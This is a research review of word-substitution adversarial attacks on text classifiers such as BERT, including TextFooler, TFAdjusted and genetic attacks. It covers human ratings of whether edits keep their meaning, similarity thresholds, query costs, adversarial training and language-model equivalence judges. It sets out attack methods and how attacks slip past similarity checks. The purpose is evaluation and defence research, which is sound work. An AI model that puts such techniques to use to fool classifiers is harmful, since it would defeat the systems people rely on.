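Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 adversarial examples from MR, made against an LSTM, and 100 from SNLI, made against BERT. In one task, two native English speakers independently labelled a shuffled mixture of original and edited texts. The labels for the two versions of a text agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. If the attack caused all of the disagreement on SNLI, its success rate there would fall from 95.5% to about 81% after excluding examples whose correct label had changed. But some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency between readings.

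In another task, judges chose "similar", "ambiguous" or "dissimilar" to say whether the edited sentence kept the meaning of the original. With these answers scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. An average of 0.91 could mean that 9% of the answers were "dissimilar", or that 18% were "ambiguous" and none were "dissimilar". The wording is lenient, because two sentences that share most of their words can be similar without meaning the same thing. When Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's examples averaged only 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5.

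The judges also rated grammar on a five-point scale. Edited texts scored 4.01 on MR and 4.27 on SNLI, compared with 4.22 and 4.50 for the originals. The paper still lists grammatical errors as frequent. In one such error, the attack replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". In another example, it replaced "shows" with a synonym for the wrong sense of the word, producing a man who "testify the ransom money".

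A third kind of error shows why SNLI had the lower label agreement. The premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, its meaning stays similar, but the premise no longer implies it, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. In a film review, the same replacement would probably not change the sentiment label. A minimum similarity that preserves labels well enough for sentiment may therefore be too low for sentence pairs.

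An earlier attack got about the same label agreement on sentiment without a sentence encoder. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 edited versions of a text, combines the ones that fool the victim model best, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. For each word, it considers the eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance in a counter-fitted space, then uses a language model to select the four that fit the context best. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in IMDB reviews and 25% in SNLI sentence pairs. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the sentence pairs.

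Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the edited reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment, compared with TextFooler's 92% on MR. The comparison is loose because reviews are much longer than MR sentences and may keep their sentiment more easily, and because the rule on word vectors was stricter than TextFooler's, with a minimum cosine of 0.75 according to Morris and colleagues. The volunteers also rated similarity from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly below the midpoint of 2.5, although Alzantot and colleagues describe the perceived difference as small. The edits seem to have preserved the sentiment even though readers could easily notice the changes.

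### Training on the examples

Jin and colleagues ran a preliminary test of adversarial training. They attacked the MR and SNLI training sets and added the texts that fooled BERT, with their original labels, to the original data. They then retrained BERT and repeated the attack on the new model.

| | After-attack accuracy, MR | Words changed, MR | After-attack accuracy, SNLI | Words changed, SNLI |
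| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 11.5% | 16.7% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| With adversarial examples | 18.7% | 21.0% | 8.3% | 20.1% |

The retrained models were harder to attack, but TextFooler still succeeded most of the time. If accuracy on clean MR text stayed at 86%, the attack's success rate fell only from 87% to about 78%. The table does not give clean accuracy after retraining, so it doesn't show whether retraining lowered it. Because TextFooler both generated the training examples and tested the retrained models, the gain may be specific to the kind of word that TextFooler picks.

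Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM against TextFooler, and some of its resistance carried over to other attacks. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 39% under BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, and from 23% to 40% under the misspelling attack DeepWordBug. However, two other attacks did more damage to it than before.

Alzantot and colleagues found no benefit from adversarial training a year before TextFooler. They made 1,000 adversarial examples from the IMDB training set, added them to its 25,000 reviews and trained their LSTM from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added examples correctly, but new attacks on the test set succeeded as often as before. The researchers take this as a sign of how varied the attack's edits are.

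The two experiments differ in victim model, attack and dataset, so they don't directly contradict each other. The added examples made up less than 4% of the LSTM's training data, which may have been too few. But Morris and colleagues later repeated the MR experiment with BERT and TextFooler, averaged over five random seeds, and found no significant change in robustness. That makes the gain from 11.5% to 18.7% look unreliable, since Jin and colleagues report a single figure for each dataset with no spread across training runs.

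Another result from Jin and colleagues may help explain why a fixed set of examples does so little. They gave two models IMDB reviews edited to fool a third, and the two still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. Many of the edits exploit weaknesses specific to one trained model. A model retrained from scratch may not share those weaknesses, and a new attack will search for the weaknesses it does have.

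Neither study trained a model on examples made without its similarity rules. For TextFooler this would have been a small extra step, because Jin and colleagues already had a version of the attack without the sentence-level check.

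## TFAdjusted and the effect of a stricter minimum

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler with one of its similarity checks removed. In 2020 Morris and colleagues instead made the checks stricter, until people agreed on average that the edited texts kept their meaning, and called the result TFAdjusted. It uses the same search as TextFooler, but against BERT it succeeded on only 5% to 15% of inputs, depending on the dataset, compared with 85% to 95% for TextFooler. The researchers also trained models on examples from each version, and neither set made the models significantly harder to attack. That comparison can't show which kind of example is better for training, because TextFooler produced nine times as many examples as TFAdjusted.

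### Similar texts and texts with the same meaning

Jin and colleagues asked judges whether two sentences were similar, which Morris and colleagues thought was too lenient. One TextFooler edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the full sentence's thirteen words are unchanged, so a judge could reasonably call the two versions similar even though the edit removed the praise.

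The researchers ran their own survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed people the original and altered passages side by side and asked how far they agreed that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). Ten people rated each of 100 examples per dataset. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp, a set of customer reviews. The overall average was 3.28, closer to "not sure" (3) than to "agree".

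The wording of the question probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier ratings, but nobody asked the same people both questions about the same examples. The new survey also highlighted the characters that differed, which draws attention to the edits. The raters often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues did worse, averaging 2.70. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because of its sentence encoder, which the genetic attack lacks. If they are right, this is some evidence that a sentence-level check helps preserve meaning, which TextFooler's own ablation left open. The word-vector rules can't explain the gap, since the genetic attack's rule was stricter. But the genetic attack could change up to 20% of the words in an IMDB review, while TextFooler changed only 6%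 on average, so the number of edits may matter as much as the encoder.

### How people's ratings set the new minimums

To set the minimum for word vectors, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02 and chose a minimum of 0.9 based on the average answers.

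Some attacks limit the distance between word vectors instead of the cosine. For vectors u and v of length 1, separated by an angle θ, the two are equivalent:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A minimum cosine of ε therefore corresponds to a maximum distance of √(2 − 2ε) between a word and its replacement. TextFooler's working minimum of 0.5 allows a distance of 1, the genetic attack's 0.75 allows 0.71, and TFAdjusted's 0.9 allows 0.45, less than half of TextFooler's maximum.

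For the sentence encoder, they kept the word minimum at 0.9 and generated examples at five minimum cosines, from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 examples at each setting, and on average the raters agreed that the examples at 0.98 preserved meaning. All of these examples had also passed the word minimum, so the ratings support 0.98 only in combination with it. An attack that used 0.98 alone might produce worse examples.

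It is also unclear which encoder the 0.98 minimum applies to. The paper describes a BERT model trained to judge similarity, while the notes that Morris and colleagues published with their code name the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses. If the notes are right, the largest permitted angle between two sentence vectors fell from about 29 degrees to 11. The old and new minimums are on different scales if the paper is right, and 0.98 would need checking before anyone used it with another encoder.

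The last addition to TFAdjusted was LanguageTool, which checks grammar against thousands of written rules. TFAdjusted rejects any edit that adds an error. TextFooler often swapped a word without adjusting the article before it, producing phrases such as "a eastwards". Across 3,115 examples from TextFooler and the genetic attack, errors of this type rose from 110 in the original texts to 555 in the edited ones.

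TextAttack's documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends that other researchers also base their minimums on human ratings. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024), which uses attacks to test explanations of a model's predictions, instead lowered the word-vector minimum from 0.7 to 0.5 and kept TextFooler's loose sentence check.

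### How far the success rate fell

On IMDB, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. The table shows rounded success rates against BERT on all five datasets, and the average ratings for preserved meaning where people rated the examples.

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 85% | 14% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
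| Yelp | 93% | 5% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 87% | 11% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 95% | 7% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95% | 15% | not rated | not rated |

The average rating reached the proposed minimum of 4 on IMDB and MR and fell just below it on Yelp. An average of 4 can still include bad examples, since half could score 5 and half 3. The lack of ratings for sentence pairs is a more serious gap. Changing "kid" to "girl" in a sentence pair can reverse the correct answer, so edits that raters would accept in a review might not be valid.

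The edits also became harder to spot. People shown a shuffled mix of original and edited MR sentences correctly judged whether a computer had altered them 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's edits and 58.8% with TFAdjusted's, compared with 50% for random guessing. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts*, have since studied how easy edits are to spot separately from the other requirements on an attack.

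In ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. TFAdjusted succeeded by changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", where TextFooler had used "some clever smithereens". Several of the edits that the new rules blocked were plainly invalid. For example, TextFooler had changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", and BERT's switch from positive to negative was arguably correct. But TFAdjusted also failed on a review that called its subject "a passable date film". TextFooler had fooled BERT there by changing "passable" to "presentable", which most readers would probably accept.

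### Which rule matters most

The first version of the paper includes an ablation that removes one rule at a time. Some totals in that version differ slightly from the published ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Rules in force | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 10.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| No grammar checker | 11.5 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| No sentence-encoder minimum | 27.3 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
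| No word-vector minimum | 40.0 | 29.4 | 81.5 |

The word-vector minimum blocks the most attacks, and the grammar checker blocks hardly any that the other rules don't. The sentence check matters much more than it did in TextFooler. Removing it raised attack success on MR by 17 points, compared with about 6 when Jin and colleagues removed their looser version.

On IMDB, removing the word-vector minimum brought the attack's success rate almost back to TextFooler's 85%, even with the sentence minimum at 0.98. A long review gives the attack many more words to try replacing. If the encoder scores the whole review at once, replacing one word in 215 may also barely change the vector. A strict sentence-level minimum may therefore do little to limit attacks on long texts by itself.

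The drop might occur because the search is too weak to find the adversarial examples that remain. Morris and colleagues tested this by applying the same strict constraints to the genetic attack. It used over 100 times as many queries as TFAdjusted, but its success rate on MR was still about 11%.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by much of the same group, tested more search methods against BERT on MR, with the minimum word-vector similarity and minimum BERTScore both set to 0.9. TextFooler's search succeeded on 17.0% of the sentences, using 29 queries per sentence. The best of the other methods succeeded on only 21.8%, and one of these, particle swarm optimisation, used 2,413 queries per sentence.

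The source of the replacement words made a larger difference. When Yoo and colleagues took replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units, they kept the minimum for BERTScore but dropped the one for word vectors. TextFooler's search then succeeded on 53.6% of the same sentences, and particle swarm optimisation on 82.4%. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to existing synonym attacks when the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. The HowNet result limits what TFAdjusted can prove about BERT, because it suggests that a different list of synonyms could find many more errors. However, nobody rated the HowNet examples for meaning, so some of the extra successes may be invalid.

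### The cost of each success

Stricter rules reduced the number of queries per input, because fewer candidate texts were left to test. In a comparison on MR, TextFooler averaged 77.0 queries with a success rate of 91.1%, and TFAdjusted averaged 27.1 queries with 10.6%. But an attacker who needs a certain number of adversarial examples also pays for the failures:

queries per success = average queries per input / success rate

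TextFooler: 77.0 / 0.911 ≈ 85

TFAdjusted: 27.1 / 0.106 ≈ 256

Each success takes about three times as many queries under the strict rules. (With the 86.6% success rate that the paper gives elsewhere for TextFooler on MR, its figure would be 89.)

The calculation assumes that the query averages include failed attacks. They may cover only successful ones, as Yoo and colleagues, who use the same software, say theirs do. In that case, the queries used in failed attacks must be added. Every attack starts by ranking the words, which takes about 20 queries for an average MR sentence, so a failed attack uses at least that many. TFAdjusted fails 8.4 times for each success, so it needs at least 27 + 8.4 × 20, or about 196, queries per success. TextFooler fails about once for every ten successes, so it needs at least 79. The strict attack still needs about two and a half times as many queries.

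The strict rules leave TFAdjusted few replacements to test. If ranking words takes about 20 of its 27 queries, only about seven remain for testing replacements across the whole sentence, compared with about 57 for TextFooler.

These figures exclude calls to the sentence encoder and the grammar checker. The strict word rule leaves fewer texts to score for each input, but TFAdjusted goes through more than nine inputs per success, compared with 1.1 for TextFooler. Its total computing time per success could therefore be higher or lower than TextFooler's.

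Counting successes also favours TextFooler, because some of its successes are invalid. Even if all of TFAdjusted's examples were valid, TextFooler would take less work per valid example as long as more than a third of its own were valid. We can't tell from the ratings whether this is the case, because they are averages and don't give the share of valid examples. An attacker using TextFooler would also need a way to pick out the valid examples.

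### Training on the loose and strict examples

For the training experiment, Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 texts in the MR training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set, with the original labels, to the original data and trained new models from scratch. They used five random seeds for each augmented dataset and for the original data alone, then tested all 15 models under two attacks.

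Accuracy on clean text was slightly lower with the loose examples and slightly higher with the strict ones. Robustness did not change significantly with either set, but it varied a great deal between random seeds and even between epochs (passes through the training data) of a single run. With that much variation and only five runs per set, a moderate gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

They also use this variation to explain the gain that Jin and colleagues reported on MR. Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on the original data and one on the enlarged data, and the second may have been more robust by chance. This is a conjecture, and Jin and colleagues also saw a rise on SNLI. Two rises aren't very surprising, though, because both results would go up about one time in four if adversarial training had no effect and chance alone decided the direction.

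*BufferSearch* (2023), which introduced a later attack, reports a larger gain on the same dataset. Adversarial training raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR from 3.5% to 14.1%, while its accuracy on clean text fell from 87.9% to 85.9%. These are again single figures with no spread across runs, and the same attack was used to make the training examples and test the result. Researchers are also more likely to publish a rise than a fall. Even so, luck becomes a less convincing explanation for the gains as such results accumulate.

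### Quality and quantity

The difference in clean accuracy fits the idea that mislabelled examples do harm, since the strict rules exclude many of them, such as "a story pompous enough" labelled as praise. But the loose examples make up 43% of the enlarged training set and the strict ones only 8%, so the effect of the examples' quality can't be separated from the effect of their number.

The number of adversarial examples can produce the same pattern even when the constraints stay the same. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) added growing numbers of examples from a single attack to the training data of two classifiers. Accuracy on clean text rose until adversarial examples made up roughly 30% of the data, then fell. If that figure applied to MR, the strict set would be small enough to help accuracy and the loose set large enough to hurt it,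 whatever the quality of the examples.

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) trained a model to imitate adversarial examples written by people, then trained classifiers on the model's output. The classifiers became more robust as generated examples were added, up to 50 for each human-written one, and less robust beyond that. The paper suggests that wrong labels or overfitting to the generated examples may explain the decline. A larger set also doesn't always make up for a less suitable kind of example. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), training on four times as many misspelled texts never gave as much robustness against synonym attacks as training on TextFooler's examples.

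The strict examples may also have done so little for robustness because there were only 825 of them. Morris and colleagues suggest that researchers who want extra training data may prefer looser rules on meaning and grammar than those who want to test a model.

Comparing sets of equal size would remove the confound. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) compares attacks this way, adding 1,000 to 6,000 examples from each to a classifier's training data, but it measures only accuracy on clean text. For TFAdjusted, the simplest control would be to train on 825 of TextFooler's 7,382 examples. Enlarging the strict set to 7,382 would be much harder, because it would take about 86,000 original texts at TFAdjusted's success rate.

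A random sample of 825 TextFooler examples would still differ from TFAdjusted's examples in which texts were attacked. TFAdjusted succeeds only on texts where a very close synonym is enough to fool the victim model, and these may be unusual, such as reviews the model was already unsure about. A better control would use TextFooler's successful edits of the same originals, so that the two training sets differed only in how far the edits departed from the original meaning.

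## Whether texts that pass the similarity check keep their meaning

Most texts that pass the similarity check don't keep their meaning, if every replaced word has to mean the same as the original. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* estimates that 96% to 99% of the successful examples from four attacks fail this test. The edits change the correct label much less often. Only about 4% of TextFooler's examples pass the test, but in a later survey people gave the original label to 86% of the reviews that TextFooler had edited. Poor paraphrases can therefore still be used in adversarial training when their labels are correct.

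### What people thought of the replaced words

Hauser, Meng and colleagues later published the study as *Bert is Robust! A Case Against Word Substitution-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They trained BERT to sort news articles into four topics (the AG News dataset) and to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews, then ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. PWWS takes its replacement words from WordNet, a database of word senses and their synonyms, and applies no similarity check.

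For each attack, crowd workers judged 100 pairs of original and replacement words, and another 100 replacements shown with a few words of context. They rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so the researchers added a note explaining that fitting the same context was not enough.

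TextFooler did best, but its replacements averaged only 3.47 in context, and 24% reached 5 ("somewhat agree"). BAE's averaged 1.85, and 3% reached 5.

Most attacks change several words, so the researchers needed a way to get from single replacements to whole texts. They counted a text as valid only if all its replacements were valid:

share of valid texts ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of replacements rated 5 or higher. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid with one changed word, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The average over all successful attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

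The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are good or bad independently. If good replacements tend to occur together, the true share of valid examples is higher. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are either all good or all bad, it would be around 24% for TextFooler. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate of this share is more likely to be too high, partly because people probably judge several changes more harshly than one. The samples are also small, and BAE's figure depends on three acceptable replacements out of 100. The range of 96% to 99% is therefore uncertain, but even in the extreme case, about three quarters of TextFooler's examples would be invalid by this standard.

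### How often the label changes

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 texts from three sets of reviews. Some texts were originals, and others had been edited by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the edited texts.

The 28% of edited texts that they labelled differently include ordinary disagreement, since people also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the originals. Suppose they misread edited texts equally often, and let c be the share of edited texts whose correct label has changed:

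0.719 = 0.888 · (1 − c) + 0.112 · c

This gives c ≈ 0.22, or about 22%. The same calculation gives about 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE. TextFooler's difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

The table sets these results beside the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected.

| Attack | Minimum cosine between sentences | Replacements rated 5 or higher | Reviews given their original label |
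| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 0.88 | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | none | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 0.94 | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies used different questions, victim models and datasets, yet they rank the four attacks in the same order. BAE requires the highest sentence similarity but comes last on both measures. Only TextFooler limits the distance between word vectors. BAE accepts words to which BERT assigns a high probability in context, and "bad" is often as likely as "good". When Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between word vectors, BAE's success rate on AG News fell from 14.3% to 0.3%, and BERT-Attack's fell from 79.4% to 20.7%. For these two attacks, the word-level check blocks many edits that the sentence-level check allows.

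Limiting the share of words an attack could change would probably not have protected the labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people gave the original label, although larger edits made the meaning less clear. People also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts, compared with 21% of the originals. That suspicion matters to an attacker whose text has to get past a human reader, but not necessarily to someone who wants training data.

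### Why the checks let bad replacements through

A word can have several meanings, and many attacks pick a synonym of the wrong one. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the article, while 75.4% were synonyms of it in another sense. For example, "commend" can replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" cannot. The percentages depend on a program that guesses each word's sense and can make mistakes.

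Chiang and Lee then tested whether counter-fitted word vectors could tell correct synonyms from other replacements. They used a score where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means random guessing. The vectors scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommend" for "recommends", they scored 0.433, because these forms tend to be closer to the original word than correct synonyms are.

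A higher minimum similarity therefore favours changes of word form, and Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often made ungrammatical changes of this kind. Its grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported only 0.97 errors. TFAdjusted's ungrammatical changes may help explain why people thought its examples preserved meaning, since a wrong verb ending rarely changes a sentence's meaning.

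The Universal Sentence Encoder had the opposite weakness. Replacing words with antonyms lowered its similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, attacked the similarity model directly. In one example, the premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the attack changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The cosine similarity is 0.93, so a typical check would accept the edit. The victim model's prediction correctly changes from entailment to contradiction, but an ordinary attack would count this as a success. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example because the error is in the similarity model.

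To compare similarity models, Morris runs two attacks at each minimum similarity ε. One replaces words with WordNet synonyms and tries to fool the victim model. The other replaces at least three words with antonyms and succeeds if the similarity stays at or above ε. The constraint robustness curve plots the synonym attack's success rate against the antonym attack's as ε varies. A good check stops the antonym attack while allowing the synonym attack to succeed. The summary score is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates.

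Morris tested three victim models on each of three datasets, with 100 texts per dataset. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730, and BERTScore between 0.290 and 0.590. The encoder scored higher in all nine comparisons, once by only 0.001. In a separate test on edited SNLI sentences, BERTScore distinguished synonym edits from antonym edits better than the encoder did. Morris suggests that BERTScore may work better when only one or two words change, so the requirement to change three may have favoured the encoder.

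At any minimum similarity, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples are real errors by the victim model. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the two rates come from separate attacks with different requirements, and nobody checked that the synonym edits preserved meaning. Chiang and Lee's results for PWWS, which also uses WordNet, suggest that many such edits do not.

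### An encoder trained on labels

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tried replacing the encoder. Their Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE) averages the vectors that seven small classifiers produce for a text. They trained the classifiers on labelled datasets for tasks including sentiment, emotion and sentence-pair classification. For "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad", the Universal Sentence Encoder gives a cosine similarity of 0.90 and SPE gives 0.63. When "tasty" replaces "good", the Universal Sentence Encoder gives 0.89 and SPE gives 0.95.

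TextFooler was run with each encoder on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. Five people then rated 100 of the successful examples per setting for similarity of meaning on a scale of 1 to 4, and an example passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. The table gives the attack's usual success rate and the rate after removing the share of examples that failed this human check.

| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder, usual → corrected | SPE, usual → corrected |
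| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

SPE raised the corrected rate on every dataset, though 30% to 58% of the attacks counted as successes still failed. It was also slightly faster on film reviews, taking 0.75 seconds per text compared with 0.82. The "tasty" example suggests that SPE measures whether a word is positive as much as what it means. Two of its classifiers were trained on film and Yelp reviews, so on those tasks the check is partly a second sentiment classifier that tests whether the label has changed. This makes SPE a weaker measure of meaning, though it may help when SPE is used to filter training data.

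The corrected rates also help show how much efficiency TFAdjusted loses through its strict rules. TextFooler needs fewer queries per valid example than TFAdjusted if more than about a third of its successes are valid. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, 43% of its successes on film reviews passed (41.5 / 96.4). With SPE, TextFooler produced about 61 passing examples per 100 texts and TFAdjusted about 12, although nearly all of TFAdjusted's passed. The comparison is rough because the victim model differed from the one in the query calculation and people judged only whether the two texts had a "similar meaning". Far fewer of TextFooler's examples would pass by Hauser and colleagues' stricter standard.

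### Training on random replacements

Hauser and colleagues also tested a defence that does not run an attack. For each training batch, it uses gradients to find the most important words, up to 40% of each text. It replaces each one with a random word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine above 0.5 with the original's, choosing less similar words more often. The model trains on both the original and the edited batch. The word-vector threshold is the only similarity rule.

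They compared this with adding TextFooler's examples to the training data once, and with using a faster attack to make new examples throughout training. The table shows each model's training time and TextFooler's success rate against it.

| Training | AG News | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.0% (0.3 hours) | 90.5% (0.5 hours) |
| TextFooler examples added once | 56.2% (45 hours) | 95.1% (57 hours) |
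| New attacks throughout training | 34.5% (160 hours) | 59.5% (108 hours) |
| Random replacements | 52.4% (5.6 hours) | 29.8% (9.1 hours) |

Random replacements did better than the fixed set of TextFooler examples on both datasets and took much less time. On Yelp they also did better than new attacks, but the researchers stopped the run with new attacks after 5 passes through the data, before it had converged. The run with random replacements had 12 passes. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed within 0.3 points of the normally trained model's.

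Part of the benefit of adversarial training may come from exposing the model to rare words. The median word that TextFooler inserted into AG News articles appeared 18 times in the training data, while the median word it replaced appeared 736 times. An adversarial example could teach the model about rare words even if the substitutions changed the text's meaning.

When the model is in use, the second half of the defence makes eight copies of each input, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, and adds up the model's outputs. Together with the augmented training, this step cut TextFooler's success rate to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. However, the attacks targeted the model without this step, and the researchers applied it afterwards to the finished examples. They acknowledge that an attacker who could query the complete system might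 do better.

Much of TextFooler's success also comes from comparing each altered version of a text with the previous version. When it had to compare every version with the original instead, its success rate against the normally trained model fell to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when an edit has made that answer wrong. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), a BERT model classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. After an edit changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, the model still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%. The paper calls this an obstinate adversarial example.

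If an antonym edit gets a higher similarity score than a harmless synonym edit, any similarity threshold that accepts the synonym also accepts the antonym. Training a model to give the same answer for every text above the threshold would then teach it to ignore a change in meaning.

Chen and colleagues tested this with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near neighbours during training. They measured how often synonym attacks changed BERT's answers on MNLI and QQP, and how often replacing one word with its antonym left the answer unchanged. QQP is a set of question pairs in which the model has to identify duplicates. A2T is the faster adversarial training method from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*.

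| Training | Synonym attack success, MNLI | Antonym attack success, MNLI | Synonym attack success, QQP | Antonym attack success, QQP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much more resistant to synonym attacks but somewhat more vulnerable to antonym attacks. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, showed the same pattern. This trade-off doesn't seem inevitable, because A2T improved resistance to synonym attacks without making BERT more vulnerable to antonym attacks, though the A2T figures come from single runs.

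SAFER's replacements may explain part of the rise. Chen and colleagues describe them as neighbours in GloVe, where antonyms often have similar vectors. If they used GloVe without counter-fitting, some training examples would have had a word replaced by its antonym but kept the old label. The model would then have learned to ignore antonyms from these mislabelled examples rather than from synonym training itself.

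Balanced adversarial training uses both kinds of edit. If xₛ is a synonym edit of x, xₐ is an antonym edit, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations, the triplet version adds this term to the ordinary loss:

λ · max(0, d(x, xₛ) − d(x, xₐ) + m)

The penalty disappears once the antonym edit is at least m farther from the original than the synonym edit is. Adding the penalty cut the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI from 57.5% to 34.3% without lowering accuracy on ordinary text, but it protected less against synonym attacks than SAFER did. The antonym figures depend on an unchecked assumption that the edits changed the correct answer. Chen and colleagues excluded neutral MNLI pairs and non-duplicate questions, where an antonym was least likely to change the answer, but they give an example where changing "great" to "bad" would leave an entailment intact.

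### Language models as judges

Newer encoders can still miss negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the encoder SONAR gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to two long sentences with nearly the same meaning. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

Checking whether each text implies the other works better than measuring embedding similarity. On 100 rewritten chatbot answers in *D-Judge* (2026), this two-way test matched human judgments more often, and people confirmed 90% of the rewrites it accepted. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a language model for the same test. People do not always agree on whether two texts are equivalent. In *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), human raters judging rewritten claims had an agreement score of 0.610, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

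The two-way test takes too much computation to run on every candidate in attacks that try thousands of them. For those attacks, Sharma and colleagues require a minimum cosine similarity during the search and apply the two-way test only to the results. The similarity constraint is then a first filter, and the two-way test decides whether an example is valid.

Similarity scores from language models are less reliable. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had seven models score pairs of texts from 0 to 100. For a single sentence and its negation, the models' average scores ranged from 18 to 52. But when the negated sentence was part of a text of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or higher, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A high score is reasonable if most of the text is unchanged, but one negated sentence can reverse the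 text's label. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. For the open model Gemma, removing the descriptions of the score ranges raised the average for negated texts from 81 to 91.

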